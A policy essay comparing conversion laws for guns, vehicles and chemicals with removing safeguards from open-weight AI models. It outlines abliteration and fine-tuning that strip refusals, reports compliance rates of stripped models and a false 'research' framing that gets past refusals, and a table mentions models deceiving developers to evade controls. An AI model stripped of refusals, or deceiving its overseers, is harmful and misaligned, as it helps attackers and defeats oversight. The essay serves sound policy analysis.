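# Laws against converting legal goods into weapons and what they offer AI

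## Laws that leave a product legal and forbid its conversion

A conversion law leaves a base product legal but forbids altering it into a harmful form or supplying the means to do so. The base product might be a semi-automatic pistol, a diesel truck or a cold medicine. Legislatures have written such laws for firearms, vehicle emissions and chemicals, and the question now arises whether similar laws should cover removing the safeguards from AI models.

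United States gun law is the clearest example. In June 2025 Ethan Carter, of Hudsonville, Michigan, gave another person a conversion device, a part that makes a semi-automatic gun fire automatically. Several weeks later federal agents searched his home and found about six more of these parts, usually called "switches," and a Glock pistol with one installed. Carter pleaded guilty to one count of possessing and transferring a machinegun. According to the Justice Department's *Hudsonville Man Sentenced for Possessing and Transferring Machinegun Conversion Devices* (2026), a judge sentenced the 18-year-old to 15 months in prison, below the advisory range of 24 to 30 months, partly because of his age.

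The pistol by itself is an ordinary product. California approves handguns model by model, and its list included 54 Glocks in mid-2025, according to the California Senate Committee on Public Safety's *AB 1127* (2025), an analysis of a bill on convertible pistols. In the same document, the Brady Campaign, a gun-control group, describes the switch as "a tiny piece of metal or plastic" that costs $25 online and takes a few minutes to fit with a screwdriver. Fitting the switch to a pistol, or passing on the switch alone, is a felony. The maximum penalty is 10 years in prison and a $250,000 fine, according to the Justice Department's *Buffalo man pleads guilty to machinegun charge*.

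A loose part can lead to a machinegun conviction. The U.S. Code's *Internal Revenue Code* defines "machinegun" to include both a weapon that fires more than one shot at a single pull of the trigger and any part "designed and intended solely and exclusively" for converting a weapon into one. Carter therefore transferred a machinegun, in the legal sense, by handing over the switch.

### Five points at which a law can attach

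A conversion law can apply to the altered product, the act of altering it, the part or tool used to alter it, an ingredient, or a base product that is too easy to alter.

A rule on the altered product bans having it or passing it on. Federal law bans possessing or transferring a machine gun, with some exceptions, and federal regulations repeat the ban (eCFR, *Transfer and possession of machine guns*). Ja'Shon Spencer, 22, had a switch-equipped Glock during a drug transaction in Pennsylvania and was sentenced to three years in prison, according to the Justice Department's *Imperial Resident Sentenced to Three Years in Prison for Possession of Machinegun* (2026). Prosecutors do not have to show who fitted the switch, or when, to prove possession.

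A law can also prohibit the alteration itself. The Clean Air Act prohibits knowingly removing or disabling a vehicle's emission controls, which EPA (2020) calls "tampering." The offense is complete once the control stops working, whatever the owner does with the vehicle afterward. But alterations mostly happen in private, so investigators are more likely to find an altered vehicle than to see someone altering it.

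A law that bans the conversion part lets the state act before anyone has altered a product. In October 2024, police in Washington, D.C. stopped a driver named Gadson and saw a clear plastic bag that held dozens of 3D-printed switches. The Justice Department obtained a 21-month sentence for possessing 35 of them.

Ingredients are harder to regulate because they have lawful buyers. A precursor is a chemical with ordinary uses from which someone can also make a drug, an explosive or a chemical weapon. Pseudoephedrine, for example, relieves a blocked nose but is also a starting material for methamphetamine. American law therefore limits its sale. According to FDA (2017), a customer may buy up to 3.6 grams a day and 9 grams in 30 days, from behind the counter or a locked cabinet, after showing photo identification, and stores must generally keep a logbook. It is also unlawful for a customer to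 "knowingly or intentionally" buy more than the 30-day limit at retail, according to the DEA's *CMEA General Information*, a summary of the 2006 rules.

Finally, a law can restrict the base product itself. California's AB 1127 bars licensed dealers, from July 1, 2026, from selling semi-automatic pistols that a person can readily convert "by hand or with common household tools," as quoted by CalMatters. Minnesota is pursuing a similar end in court by suing Glock over a design that it claims a switch can easily modify (O'Neal, 2026, *1,000 'Glock switch' machine gun conversion devices seized in Hennepin Co*). A ban like California's stretches the definition of a conversion law, since it stops the sale of a product that was legal to sell. The California committee's staff asked whether what was in effect a ban on one brand was a sufficiently tailored response to criminal misuse.

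A state can regulate at several of these points at once. California already made it a crime to possess a machinegun, to intentionally convert a firearm into one, and to make, sell or possess the switch when it added the rule on pistols. Rules further removed from the altered product let the state act earlier, but they also affect more people who had no harmful purpose.

### Why legislators choose this form

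A conversion law is a middle course between two simpler ways of dealing with a dangerous alteration. Legislators could ban the base product, but that would take it from everyone who uses it properly. They could also punish only the resulting harm, such as a shooting or bombing, but that would come after people had died. A conversion law makes sense under fairly specific conditions.

The base product must have widespread lawful uses. Cold medicine does, and so do Glock pistols, which police, soldiers and private owners carry, as Gun Owners of California pointed out in opposing AB 1127.

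Most of the harm must also come from the altered form. A semi-automatic pistol fires once for each pull of the trigger and a converted one keeps firing, so the switch adds a danger that the pistol lacked. Brady, an advocacy group, chose as its example a 2022 gun battle in Sacramento in which someone fired a converted Glock. Six people died, twelve were injured, and officers recovered more than 110 shell casings, but the example does not show how many of the deaths the converted pistol caused.

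Another consideration is whether anyone has a lawful use for the altered form. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2019) limits the sale of chemicals that can go into homemade bombs. Its preamble states that above a set concentration, the risk outweighs the "negligible legitimate use" by the general public, because weaker solutions or other substances do the same job. A further passage, in EU Monitor's copy of the regulation, describes the aim as a concentration that still serves the lawful purpose and makes bomb-making significantly less likely.

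A reader can put the same conditions as questions about any product:

1. Who uses the unaltered product lawfully, and what would a ban cost them?
2. How much of the harm comes from the altered form alone? If the unaltered product already does most of the damage, policing the alteration gains little.
3. Who has a lawful reason to want the altered form, and would something else serve them nearly as well?

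Switches do well on all three questions. Explosives precursors do well only after the legislator has set a concentration limit, because the dangerous and useful versions are the same chemical at different strengths. Pseudoephedrine is an awkward fit, because the harmful form is a different substance and the state can only monitor quantities. A product that fails the first question may be suited to an ordinary ban. One that fails the third needs broad exemptions, and if they are broad enough, the law restricts very little.

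### What the state must prove, and what penalty follows

The mental element of an offense is what a person must know or intend to be guilty of it. The leading American decision on this, the Supreme Court's *Staples v. United States* (1994), concerns a converted gun. Officers had found an AR-15, the civilian and normally semi-automatic version of the military M-16, at Staples's home. Someone had filed away the metal stop that keeps an M-16 selector switch from turning to automatic, and had fitted several M-16 parts. Staples testified that the rifle had never fired automatically while he had it and that he did not know it could. The trial judge refused to instruct the jury that the government had to prove he knew, and the jury convicted him. He was sentenced to five years' probation and a $5,000 fine.

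The Supreme Court reversed, with two justices dissenting. The statute did not mention knowledge, and the majority declined to infer from that omission that the government could convict without proving it. It reasoned that Americans have long owned guns lawfully, so having one does not put the owner on notice of strict regulation, and that a statute carrying up to 10 years in prison should not readily be read to dispense with knowledge. The Court contrasted rifles with hand grenades, which it had dealt with in an earlier case, because people who know they have grenades can expect them to be regulated. It described its holding as narrow, resting on the particular device, the owner's legitimate expectations and the severity of the penalty.

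The government had asked for something close to strict liability, under which a person can be convicted without proof that they knew the facts that made their conduct illegal. Even the offenses that courts describe this way usually require some knowledge. For example, the Court said that someone who ships acid honestly believing it is distilled water would not be guilty of breaking a rule on shipping acid.

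One statute can require different mental states for different acts. The Clean Air Act forbids anyone to disable a vehicle's emission controls before its sale to the first owner, with no mention of knowledge. After that sale, it forbids only doing so "knowingly." People who make or sell defeat devices, the parts or software that bypass or disable those controls, break the law if they know or should know that a buyer will use them for that purpose. "Should know" is easier for the state to prove, because carelessness is enough. California's gun law sets a harder standard for the state, requiring that a person convert a firearm "intentionally."

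Penalties can be criminal or civil. A criminal penalty follows a conviction, which requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, and can include prison. A civil penalty is usually money, and a regulator or court can impose it on weaker proof and without a criminal record. Legislators can add the loss of a license to either. AB 1127, as it stood before the Senate committee in July 2025, set a fine of up to $1,000 for a dealer's first sale of a convertible pistol, a fine of up to $5,000 and possible loss of the license for the second, and a misdemeanor charge and mandatory loss of the license for the third.

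It can be unclear whether a ban on conversion carries criminal penalties or only civil ones. Federal prosecutors spent years bringing criminal cases over tampering with vehicles' onboard diagnostic systems, and in early 2026 the Justice Department announced that it would stop. The National Law Review's *DOJ Curbs Criminal Prosecutions for Motor Vehicle Tampering* (2026) quotes one of its stated grounds, "avoiding overcriminalization of federal environmental law." CBS News reported that the change also rested on a legal theory that the Clean Air Act makes this tampering a civil violation, not a crime. A few months earlier, President Trump had pardoned Troy Lake, a Wyoming diesel mechanic who had served seven months in prison for disabling emission controls. A drafter who wants criminal liability should therefore state it explicitly in the law rather than rely on prosecutors' interpretation.

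### Why AI raises the question

An AI model's behavior comes from its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Developers including Meta, Google, Mistral and Alibaba publish the weights of some of their models, and anyone can then download, run and alter these open-weight models. The models usually come with safeguards, the training and filters that make them decline harmful requests. A modifier can remove the trained refusals and republish the result as a safety-stripped model, which the people who make these versions tend to call "uncensored" or "abliterated."

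Removing the safeguards from open-weight AI models is now routine. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, 10a Labs (2026) counted 3,471 original safety-stripped models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026, along with 8,164 compressed copies that are easier to run on ordinary computers. The firm also found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend such models. It classed 25% of them as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous, meaning they could serve lawful or harmful ends. The figures come from keyword searches and count postings, so they give a rough idea of supply but little information about how many people use the models, or for what.

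The five points of attachment all have rough counterparts in AI: the stripped weights, the act of stripping them, the software that does it, the training examples that teach a model to comply (10a Labs found 178 datasets it classed as malicious), and an open model that is too easy to strip. The checklist is harder to satisfy. Open-weight models pass the first question easily. The second depends on how much more a stripped model offers a malicious user than the intact model or an ordinary web search does. The case is weakest on the third, because a 75% ambiguous share is far from "negligible legitimate use," even though "ambiguous" is a loose category.

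Downloading a model is lawful and ordinary, so under *Staples* it looks more like owning a rifle than possessing a grenade. If Congress set long prison terms for possessing a model with its safeguards removed, and the statute did not mention knowledge, courts would probably require proof that the defendant knew the safeguards were gone.

Someone drafting a conversion law for AI has to settle roughly the following, in this order:

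1. What does removing the safeguards change about the model, and is that change the source of the harm?
2. Which existing laws already reach the modifier, the developer or the host (the site that stores and serves the copies)?
3. What exactly is the forbidden item, and what test separates it from a lawful modification?
4. Should the law restrict base models that convert too easily?
5. Which installers, sellers and hosts should answer for conversions, and what must they have known?
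6. Should the law control ingredients, and at what threshold?
7. Which research, security testing and speech should it exempt?
8. How can anyone enforce the ban when a copy costs nothing to make?
9. Does the resulting text give sensible answers in concrete cases?

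## What changes when an AI model's safeguards are removed

Removing an AI model's safeguards changes which requests it answers but adds little new ability, unlike fitting a switch to a pistol. Most of what makes the answers dangerous was already in the weights that the developer published.

### How a model comes to decline requests

Developers build a chat model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a very wide range of writing, and it gains most of its knowledge and skill. Unless the developer filters that writing, it includes material on explosives, hacking and fraud. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that core knowledge comes mostly from pretraining and is hard for developers to remove afterwards.

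After pretraining, developers give the model safety training. They train it on harmful requests paired with refusals, or on people's preferences between answers, until it declines harmful requests fairly reliably. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes this stage as a routing problem. A request about a weapon already produces a recognizable pattern of activity inside the pretrained model, and safety training connects that pattern to a refusal instead of an answer.

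A model's *capability* is what it can do when it answers. Its *disposition* is its tendency to answer some requests and decline others. Removing the refusals changes the disposition and leaves most of the capability in place.

People who modify a model can cheaply edit or train away its refusals. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the spread of a model's risks is irreversible once its developer releases the weights. Casper and colleagues judge that enough fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) can undo any model's safeguards, so techniques that resist tampering can only make removing them more laborious.

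A diesel truck is therefore a closer parallel than a converted pistol. The engine always produced the pollutants, and the emission controls caught them before they left the exhaust. Similarly, how dangerous a model is without its safeguards depends mainly on the base model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), OpenAI reported that adversarially fine-tuned versions of its open-weight gpt-oss models still fell short of high capability thresholds. Removing the safeguards from a model that had crossed those thresholds would be much more serious. The same report put the best open-weight models about a year behind the best closed ones, so the potential danger of stripped models keeps growing.

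Disposition and capability are not fully separate. Removing refusals can damage a model's other abilities. A modifier can also train a model on harmful material, which may add abilities that the original lacked. Casper and colleagues give the example of altered open-weight image generators, which have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Adding an ability is much closer to fitting a switch, and a law that mentioned only the removal of refusals might not cover it.

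### Losing refusals by accident

Many businesses fine-tune open-weight models for ordinary purposes, such as answering questions about their own products. Such fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when none of the training examples is harmful.

Guo and colleagues tested two fairly small models, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion. They gave some copies extra safety training until the copies gave no unsafe answers to the harmful prompts in a standard test. Then they fine-tuned these copies on 100 everyday examples of instructions and answers. Afterwards, the copies gave unsafe answers to between 59.6% and 85.7% of the harmful prompts, depending on the model, the examples and the earlier safety training.

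Knowledge declined less. The Llama copy with the 85.7% result fell from 66.5% to 52.5% on a broad multiple-choice exam. The matching Qwen copy lost only about three points, although it now gave unsafe answers to 72.4% of harmful prompts.

Other researchers had suggested that a few unusual examples in the training data cause most of the damage to a model's safety training. Guo and colleagues tested this by selecting the harmless examples that should have interfered least with that training. The rate of unsafe answers still exceeded 50% in every version they tried, so a business could not reliably avoid the problem by choosing its data carefully.

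Their explanation is that fine-tuning disturbs the connection between recognizing a harmful request and refusing it, but leaves the recognition intact. The repairs support this. After the 100-example fine-tuning, ten safety examples were enough to bring the rate of unsafe answers back to zero. Making every answer begin with an apology, without retraining, cut the rate from 85.7% to about 35% in one Llama copy and from 59.6% to about 2% in another. Such small interventions should not have worked if the fine-tuning had erased the model's ability to recognize harmful requests.

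The 85.7% figure is probably close to a worst case. When the researchers used a lighter form of fine-tuning that adjusts only a small part of the model, 0.1% to 24.5% of harmful prompts got unsafe answers after training on 100 examples, and 9% to 59% did after 5,000. The researchers used only English prompts, and it is not known whether much larger models are as fragile.

Still, a company could adapt a model to handle warehouse queries, end up with one that answers many harmful requests, and never find out, because nobody there would think to ask it about explosives. The company would be in roughly the position Staples claimed to be in, owning a rifle he did not know could fire automatically. A rule based only on the model's behavior would cover the company. But a duty to test an adapted model and restore its refusals looks fairly cheap to meet, at least for models of this size.

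### What stripped models will answer

Models whose safeguards have been deliberately removed comply with most harmful requests. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, gave the same 50 prompts to 20 modified models and five unmodified ones. GPT-5 graded the responses, and its grades matched Sokhansanj's in 99.3% of a sample of 300. Counting partial answers, the unmodified models complied with 19.2% of the prompts on average and the modified ones with 80.0%. Compliance with requests such as writing a phishing script rose from almost zero to more than 75%. Larger models were not consistently more compliant than smaller ones.

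The models without safeguards could still write coherent text. About 3% of their responses were errors or nonsense, compared with none from the unmodified models. But coherent instructions can be wrong, and Sokhansanj graded whether a model complied, not whether its answer would work. The prompts also varied in how dangerous they were. Some asked for drug synthesis or a scam aimed at the elderly. Others were based on Chinese content rules and asked for a poem praising Tibetan independence, or a post questioning the Communist Party's part in the Cultural Revolution, which are lawful to write in most democracies. The 80% figure therefore measures how often these models complied, and it overstates how often they say something dangerous.

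A benchmark from July 2026 comes closer to measuring danger. Tech Against Terrorism, a London-based non-profit, tested 27 leading models, 23 of them open-weight, with almost 2,500 prompts based on real terrorist uses. It recorded whether a model complied and whether the answer gave "uplift," meaning usable help beyond what a web search easily finds. According to *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026), each prompt was a single question in English with no follow-up, and the set covered 26 of the 151 kinds of misuse the organization had identified.

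Two of the 27 models had their safeguards removed, and they complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Across all 27 models, 57% of responses were full refusals, and another 15% began with a refusal but then supplied the content. About a third of all responses gave usable uplift.

The two models whose safeguards were removed cannot account for most of that third. If each model received the same number of prompts, they produced about 7% of the responses. Even if all of those were usable, the other 25 models must have produced more than three quarters of the usable responses with their safeguards in place.

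The effect of removing safeguards also varies by subject. Removing refusals makes a large difference for explosives, where the models refused about 80% of requests. It makes much less difference for knives, improvised chemical weapons and acquiring firearms, where they refused only about a third. Falsely presenting an identical request as research also got past many of the safeguards, raising compliance from 17% to 42%. The test allowed only one attempt per request, so a persistent user would probably get more from an intact model than it measured.

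For that user, a stripped model is mainly more reliable, because the user doesn't need excuses or clever wording to get an answer. It may also be more encouraging. In May 2026 Samuel Hunter, a scientist at NCITE, a counterterrorism research consortium in Nebraska, told NPR for *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* that some stripped models had a "bubbly persona" that praised a user's plan to build a bomb. Hunter worried about the effect on someone with no other social connections.

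A person can run an open-weight model offline if it fits on their computer, whether or not its safeguards have been removed. No company can then see the questions or close the account, and a law against removing safeguards would not change that.

### How many there are

Published counts of models with their safeguards removed differ, largely because they are based on different search terms, dates and units. Almost all of them count Hugging Face *repositories*, the pages where users post models.

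| Date | Source | What the count covers | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | NPR | Models listed as "abliterated" | about 600 |
| September 2025 | Sokhansanj | Text models matching a broad list of keywords | 8,608 |
| March 2026 | *Uncensored Open-weight Models* | Originals, compressed copies, merged models and training datasets | 12,360 |
| May 2026 | NPR | Models listed as "abliterated" | over 6,000 |

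The two NPR figures are the only pair that use the same term, "abliterated", and they show a tenfold rise in about two years. The term refers to one family of methods, so part of the rise may come from modifiers switching from other methods. NPR cites NCITE research showing that abliterated models now outnumber models whose safeguards were removed in other ways.

Sokhansanj's number is larger than NPR's, even though it is earlier, because the search also included "uncensored," "jailbreak," "unlock" and "roleplay," among other terms. A model built for role-play may never have lost its refusals. 10a Labs used an AI classifier to check its candidates and discarded about 30% as false matches, but nobody checked the classifier's results. Its total is still the highest because about two thirds of it consists of compressed copies of other people's stripped models. The number of originals is a better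 measure of how much stripping takes place, though the total better reflects how easy stripped models are to find.

Later counts have the same problem. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Hugging Face held more than 6,500 models in July 2026 with at least one of three labels for missing safeguards. In September, the French web consultant and trainer Julien Guézennec found 8,159 by searching only for the word "abliterated" (*IA sans censure (abliterated)*, 2026). A search of uploaders' labels probably misses models that a search of names and descriptions would find.

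These searches would miss models that lost their refusals by accident, since their makers have no reason to label them. Sokhansanj tracked 43.1 million downloads across the 8,608 repositories, close to the 38.4 million for a single popular unmodified model. Downloads are only a rough guide to use, because one person may download the same model many times. Hugging Face held over 2 million models at the time, so those with safeguards removed made up less than half of one percent.

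### What is known about harm

The evidence of harm from text models with their safeguards removed is mostly anecdotal. NPR found accounts on X whose owners said they had used such models to make pornography. A member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research the explosives needed to destroy Trump Tower. On a cybercrime forum, a user recommended a tool that removes safeguards to someone who wanted help with scam calls. These are users' own claims and advice, and none of them is a completed attack.

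Tech Against Terrorism keeps a list of more than 30 public cases in which AI served as an operational assistant in terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence. The cases involve at least 11 AI tools and are linked to more than 70 deaths, but this does not show that the attacks would have failed, or not happened, without AI.

When reporters can name the AI tool an attacker used, it is often an ordinary chatbot. DW's *Could AI help al-Qaida and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) describes a 16-year-old in Pirkkala, Finland, who wrote a manifesto with ChatGPT's help before stabbing classmates in May 2025. British Columbia plans to sue OpenAI for failing to report the violent ChatGPT activity of an 18-year-old who carried out a mass school shooting in February 2026. A ban on models with their safeguards removed would not have applied to either case.

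That pattern may partly reflect what investigators can see. A company that runs a chatbot can keep records of conversations, and police can ask for them. The developer of an open-weight model has no record of what people ask the model on their own computers, so stripped models could be underrepresented among the known cases.

Researchers also disagree about how much any AI model contributes to an attack. Rueben Dass, of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, told DW that AI may give an attacker information faster but is unlikely to make an attack more successful, and that bomb-making information is fairly easy to find elsewhere online. Adam Hadley, who directs Tech Against Terrorism, accepts that a determined person will find most of it. He worries about people who lacked the time or ability to do so, and about the difference between having a bomb-making manual and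 having "a bomb-making coach." The benchmark partly supports Hadley, since it found answers better than a quick web search, but it cannot show whether anyone would act on them.

### Who uses stripped models lawfully

Some people need a model that does not refuse. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that such models help with cybersecurity research and catching bad actors. Hunter said police may use a modified model to simulate possible terrorist attacks. For the research described above, Sokhansanj had to download and run 20 stripped models to measure how they behave. Guézennec uses one in training courses, asking it and Anthropic's Claude the same question so that the class can see what safety training does.

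Most use of models with their safeguards removed appears fairly ordinary. Of the applications that 10a Labs found on GitHub, 37% were general-purpose chatbots, 16% were cybersecurity tools and 16% processed documents, according to *Uncensored Open-weight Models*. The rest included sexual role-play, story writing and coding tools. Some companies openly sell access to these models.

Some of these people may not need a stripped model. An intact model could probably handle most document processing and much of what people ask a general chatbot. A security researcher or a police trainer often has no substitute, because safety training teaches models to decline exactly the requests they need answered. Fiction writers fall in between, depending on how violent or sexual the story is. NPR notes that users of ordinary chatbots complain about refusals of innocuous requests, and a stripped model is one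 way around them.

The developer of one removal tool gave NPR a broader defense, saying that a "very small set of entities" now decides what AI models may say. Sokhansanj found that unmodified Chinese models answered prompts based on China's content rules less often than unmodified Western models did. Someone in Ohio who modifies a Chinese model so that it will discuss Tibet has removed what the model's developer would call a safeguard. A law that protected every refusal a developer trained into a model would make that person an offender, so even legislators who don't accept the whole argument have to decide which refusals the law should protect.

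## What present law says about modified AI models

None of the main AI laws in the European Union and the United States forbids removing a model's safeguards. Their drafters wrote the provisions on modified models to settle who must assess risks and file reports. Depending on the law, these provisions cover only modifications that use enough computing power or that the original developer makes. A model whose safeguards have been removed usually meets neither condition.

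### Europe's one-third rule

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places duties on the *provider* of a general-purpose AI model, normally the company that develops it and puts it on the market. A provider must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models that pose what the Act calls "systemic risk" must also test for serious dangers and reduce them. The Act presumes this risk once training takes more than 10²⁵ operations (single additions or multiplications).

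Businesses often modify general-purpose AI models, so the European Commission had to decide when a modifier becomes a provider. Under its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), this happens when the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission offers a threshold for applying this principle, under which a modifier takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original model.

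Llama 3.1, the Meta model with 8 billion weights that Guo and colleagues tested, is an example of where this line falls. Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words, and training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token.

| Step | Sum | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion | about 7 × 10²³ |
| The one-third line | 7 × 10²³ ÷ 3 | about 2.4 × 10²³ |
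| Fine-tuning on a million tokens | 6 × 8 billion × 1 million | about 5 × 10¹⁶ |

The fine-tuning used about one five-millionth of the computation needed to reach the threshold. A data-center chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish the fine-tuning in two minutes but take about 19 years to reach the threshold.

A million tokens is also more than a modifier needs. Guo and colleagues removed most of this model's refusals with 100 everyday examples. Even at 500 tokens an example and ten passes through the set, the training would use half a million tokens. Abliteration can use fewer and involves no training in the ordinary sense. The modifier runs harmful and harmless prompts through the model, finds the pattern of internal activity that accompanies refusals, and edits the weights to suppress it.

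Developers often keep their computing figures private, so the Commission provides a fallback threshold. It generally treats a model as general-purpose above 10²³ operations, and the fallback for a model without systemic risk is a third of that. The million-token job is still about 700,000 times too small to reach it.

Someone who met the threshold would have trained the model on about five trillion more tokens, perhaps to teach it several new languages, and might have left every refusal in place. Removing a model's refusals takes almost no further training, so it would fall below the threshold.

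The Commission's high threshold is partly defensible because its purpose was to decide who must do paperwork, and a lower one would have covered thousands of businesses that adapt a model to their own products. The Commission acknowledged that few modifications would currently meet the threshold. Those who do meet it have duties only for their modification, such as documenting the new training data. If the model does not pose systemic risk, nothing requires them to restore its refusals.

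The one-third figure is only indicative, so a regulator could return to the principle and argue that removing a very capable model's safeguards significantly changes its systemic risk. That argument might work for a model already in the systemic-risk category, but it would be weak for one with 8 billion weights.

### California's vetoed bill

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that dealt with altered copies much more directly. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. It defined a "covered model derivative" to include unmodified copies, copies altered by means other than fine-tuning, certain copies fine-tuned with limited computing, and copies combined with other software.

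The developer's duties extended to these derivatives. Before release, a developer had to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling "critical harm," such as a chemical attack with mass casualties or a cyberattack doing at least $500 million in damage. Responsibility passed to a modifier only if they spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning that used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The modified model then counted as a new covered model, and the modifier as its developer.

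That threshold is 30% of 10²⁶, close to the fraction the Commission later chose. Under the European guidelines, a modifier below the Commission's threshold takes on no duties as a provider, whereas SB 1047 would have kept the original developer responsible for a modified version it had never seen. An abliterated copy of a covered model fitted the bill's definition of a derivative, as a copy altered without fine-tuning, but the bill put no duty on the person who abliterated it.

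Companies that publish model weights objected that they could not control what strangers did with a download. Supporters answered that developers choose whether to publish and can foresee that someone will remove the model's refusals. The disagreement is about whether developers should have to make the base model itself resist tampering.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He objected mainly that it regulated only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialized ones could be as dangerous. The objection is a good one for stripping, because many stripped models are small enough to run on an ordinary computer.

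### The state laws that followed

California's next attempt, SB 53, became law in 2025 and has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027 (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July (Morrison Foerster, 2026, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*).

All three laws concern *frontier models*, which they define as models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The 8-billion-weight Llama was trained with about 1/140 of that number. According to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, the laws impose largely the same duties. Large developers must publish a safety framework, and developers must publish a report when they release a frontier model and notify the state of serious incidents. California allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation,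 while New York and Illinois allow up to $3 million for violations after the first.

This scheme addresses modification in three places. First, a developer must count later fine-tuning as well as the original training run toward the computing threshold. Second, it must publish a new report before releasing a substantially modified version of a frontier model. Third, unauthorized modification of a frontier model's weights can be a "critical safety incident," which the developer must report within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York and Illinois.

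These duties fall on developers. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, at least the threshold amount of computing to train a model. A person who downloads a frontier model and removes its safeguards uses far less than that, so they don't have to report to the state.

The incident rule does not close this gap either, because the state laws require actual harm. In California, an unauthorized change to a model's weights counts as an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, as the legal site Counsel Stack reproduces it, also excludes information that is already publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. That exclusion would probably cover much of the information about explosives that a model with its safeguards removed would provide.

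### The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a discussion draft of a similar federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). It kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and would apply only to developers with more than $50 million in annual revenue, which would exclude nearly all the individuals who post stripped models.

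The draft defines "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a model "is deployed" that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Its examples are enabling a new fine-tuning capability, adding a feature and releasing the weights. Stripping the safeguards from a model after someone else has released its weights probably does not count, because that changes how the model behaves, not how it is deployed.

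The draft's definition of a critical safety incident includes unauthorized modification of a frontier model's weights and, unlike the state laws, does not require anyone to have been hurt. It clearly covers a thief who breaks into a company's servers and tampers with a secret model. Whether it covers changes to an open-weight model depends on the meaning of "unauthorized," which the draft does not define. If the developer's license lets anyone alter the weights, removing the safeguards is authorized. If the license forbids removing them, doing so might be an incident, and the developer might have to report each stripped copy it discovered to a federal agency within 15 days, which the sponsors are very unlikely to have intended.

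The draft listed "a failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures" as an incident in its own right. That phrase could also have covered stripping, because trained refusals are such a measure and stripping makes them fail.

That phrase did not last. In July the sponsors moved the frontier provisions into a stand-alone bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which proposed audits and transparency reports for frontier developers, as Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, reported. The definitions of an incident compare as follows:

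| Event | SB 53 | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized change to a frontier model's weights | Only if death or injury results | Yes | Yes |
| Failure of a safeguard, without harm | No | Yes | No |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | Yes | Not listed separately | Yes |
| Model deceives its developer to evade controls | Yes, if it materially raises catastrophic risk | No | Yes, if it materially raises catastrophic risk |

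The July bill kept the June definition of substantial modification almost word for word and gave a Commerce Department official 180 days to write criteria for applying it. Those criteria could mention the removal of refusals, but they would still bind only developers. The bill required large developers to protect only "nonpublic model weights" from unauthorized modification, which leaves out open-weight models. Its definition of a frontier developer, much like California's, refers to the computing power used in training.

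The June draft would also have limited states' own conversion laws. For three years, it would have barred states from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, while leaving them free to regulate distribution and use, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. A state ban on distributing stripped models would probably have survived, but a ban on stripping them would have been at more risk because fine-tuning is arguably part of development. FPF expected the line to be hard to draw for laws that affect how a model is fine-tuned before release.

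H.R. 9925, the July bill, went to two House committees on the day its sponsors introduced it, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported on December 4 that Trahan had since published a revised version, which Obernolte was not formally sponsoring. Bills that have not passed lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

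### The SAFE AI Act and fine-tuned versions

The strongest of the current proposals is the SAFE AI Act. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline on November 19, and a discussion draft followed about two weeks later. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) lists planned civil penalties, emergency powers over dangerous models, and a federal "floor – not a ceiling" that lets states go further, but does not mention modified models.

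According to Hashim and colleagues, the draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary block the release of a model that seems unacceptably dangerous. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. The two rival bills are Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require a license before release. Both rely on independent organizations for testing. None of the three would override stronger state laws, so a state could still enact a conversion law if any of them passed.

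Power to block a release is the part that matters most for open-weight models, because it operates before anyone can download them.

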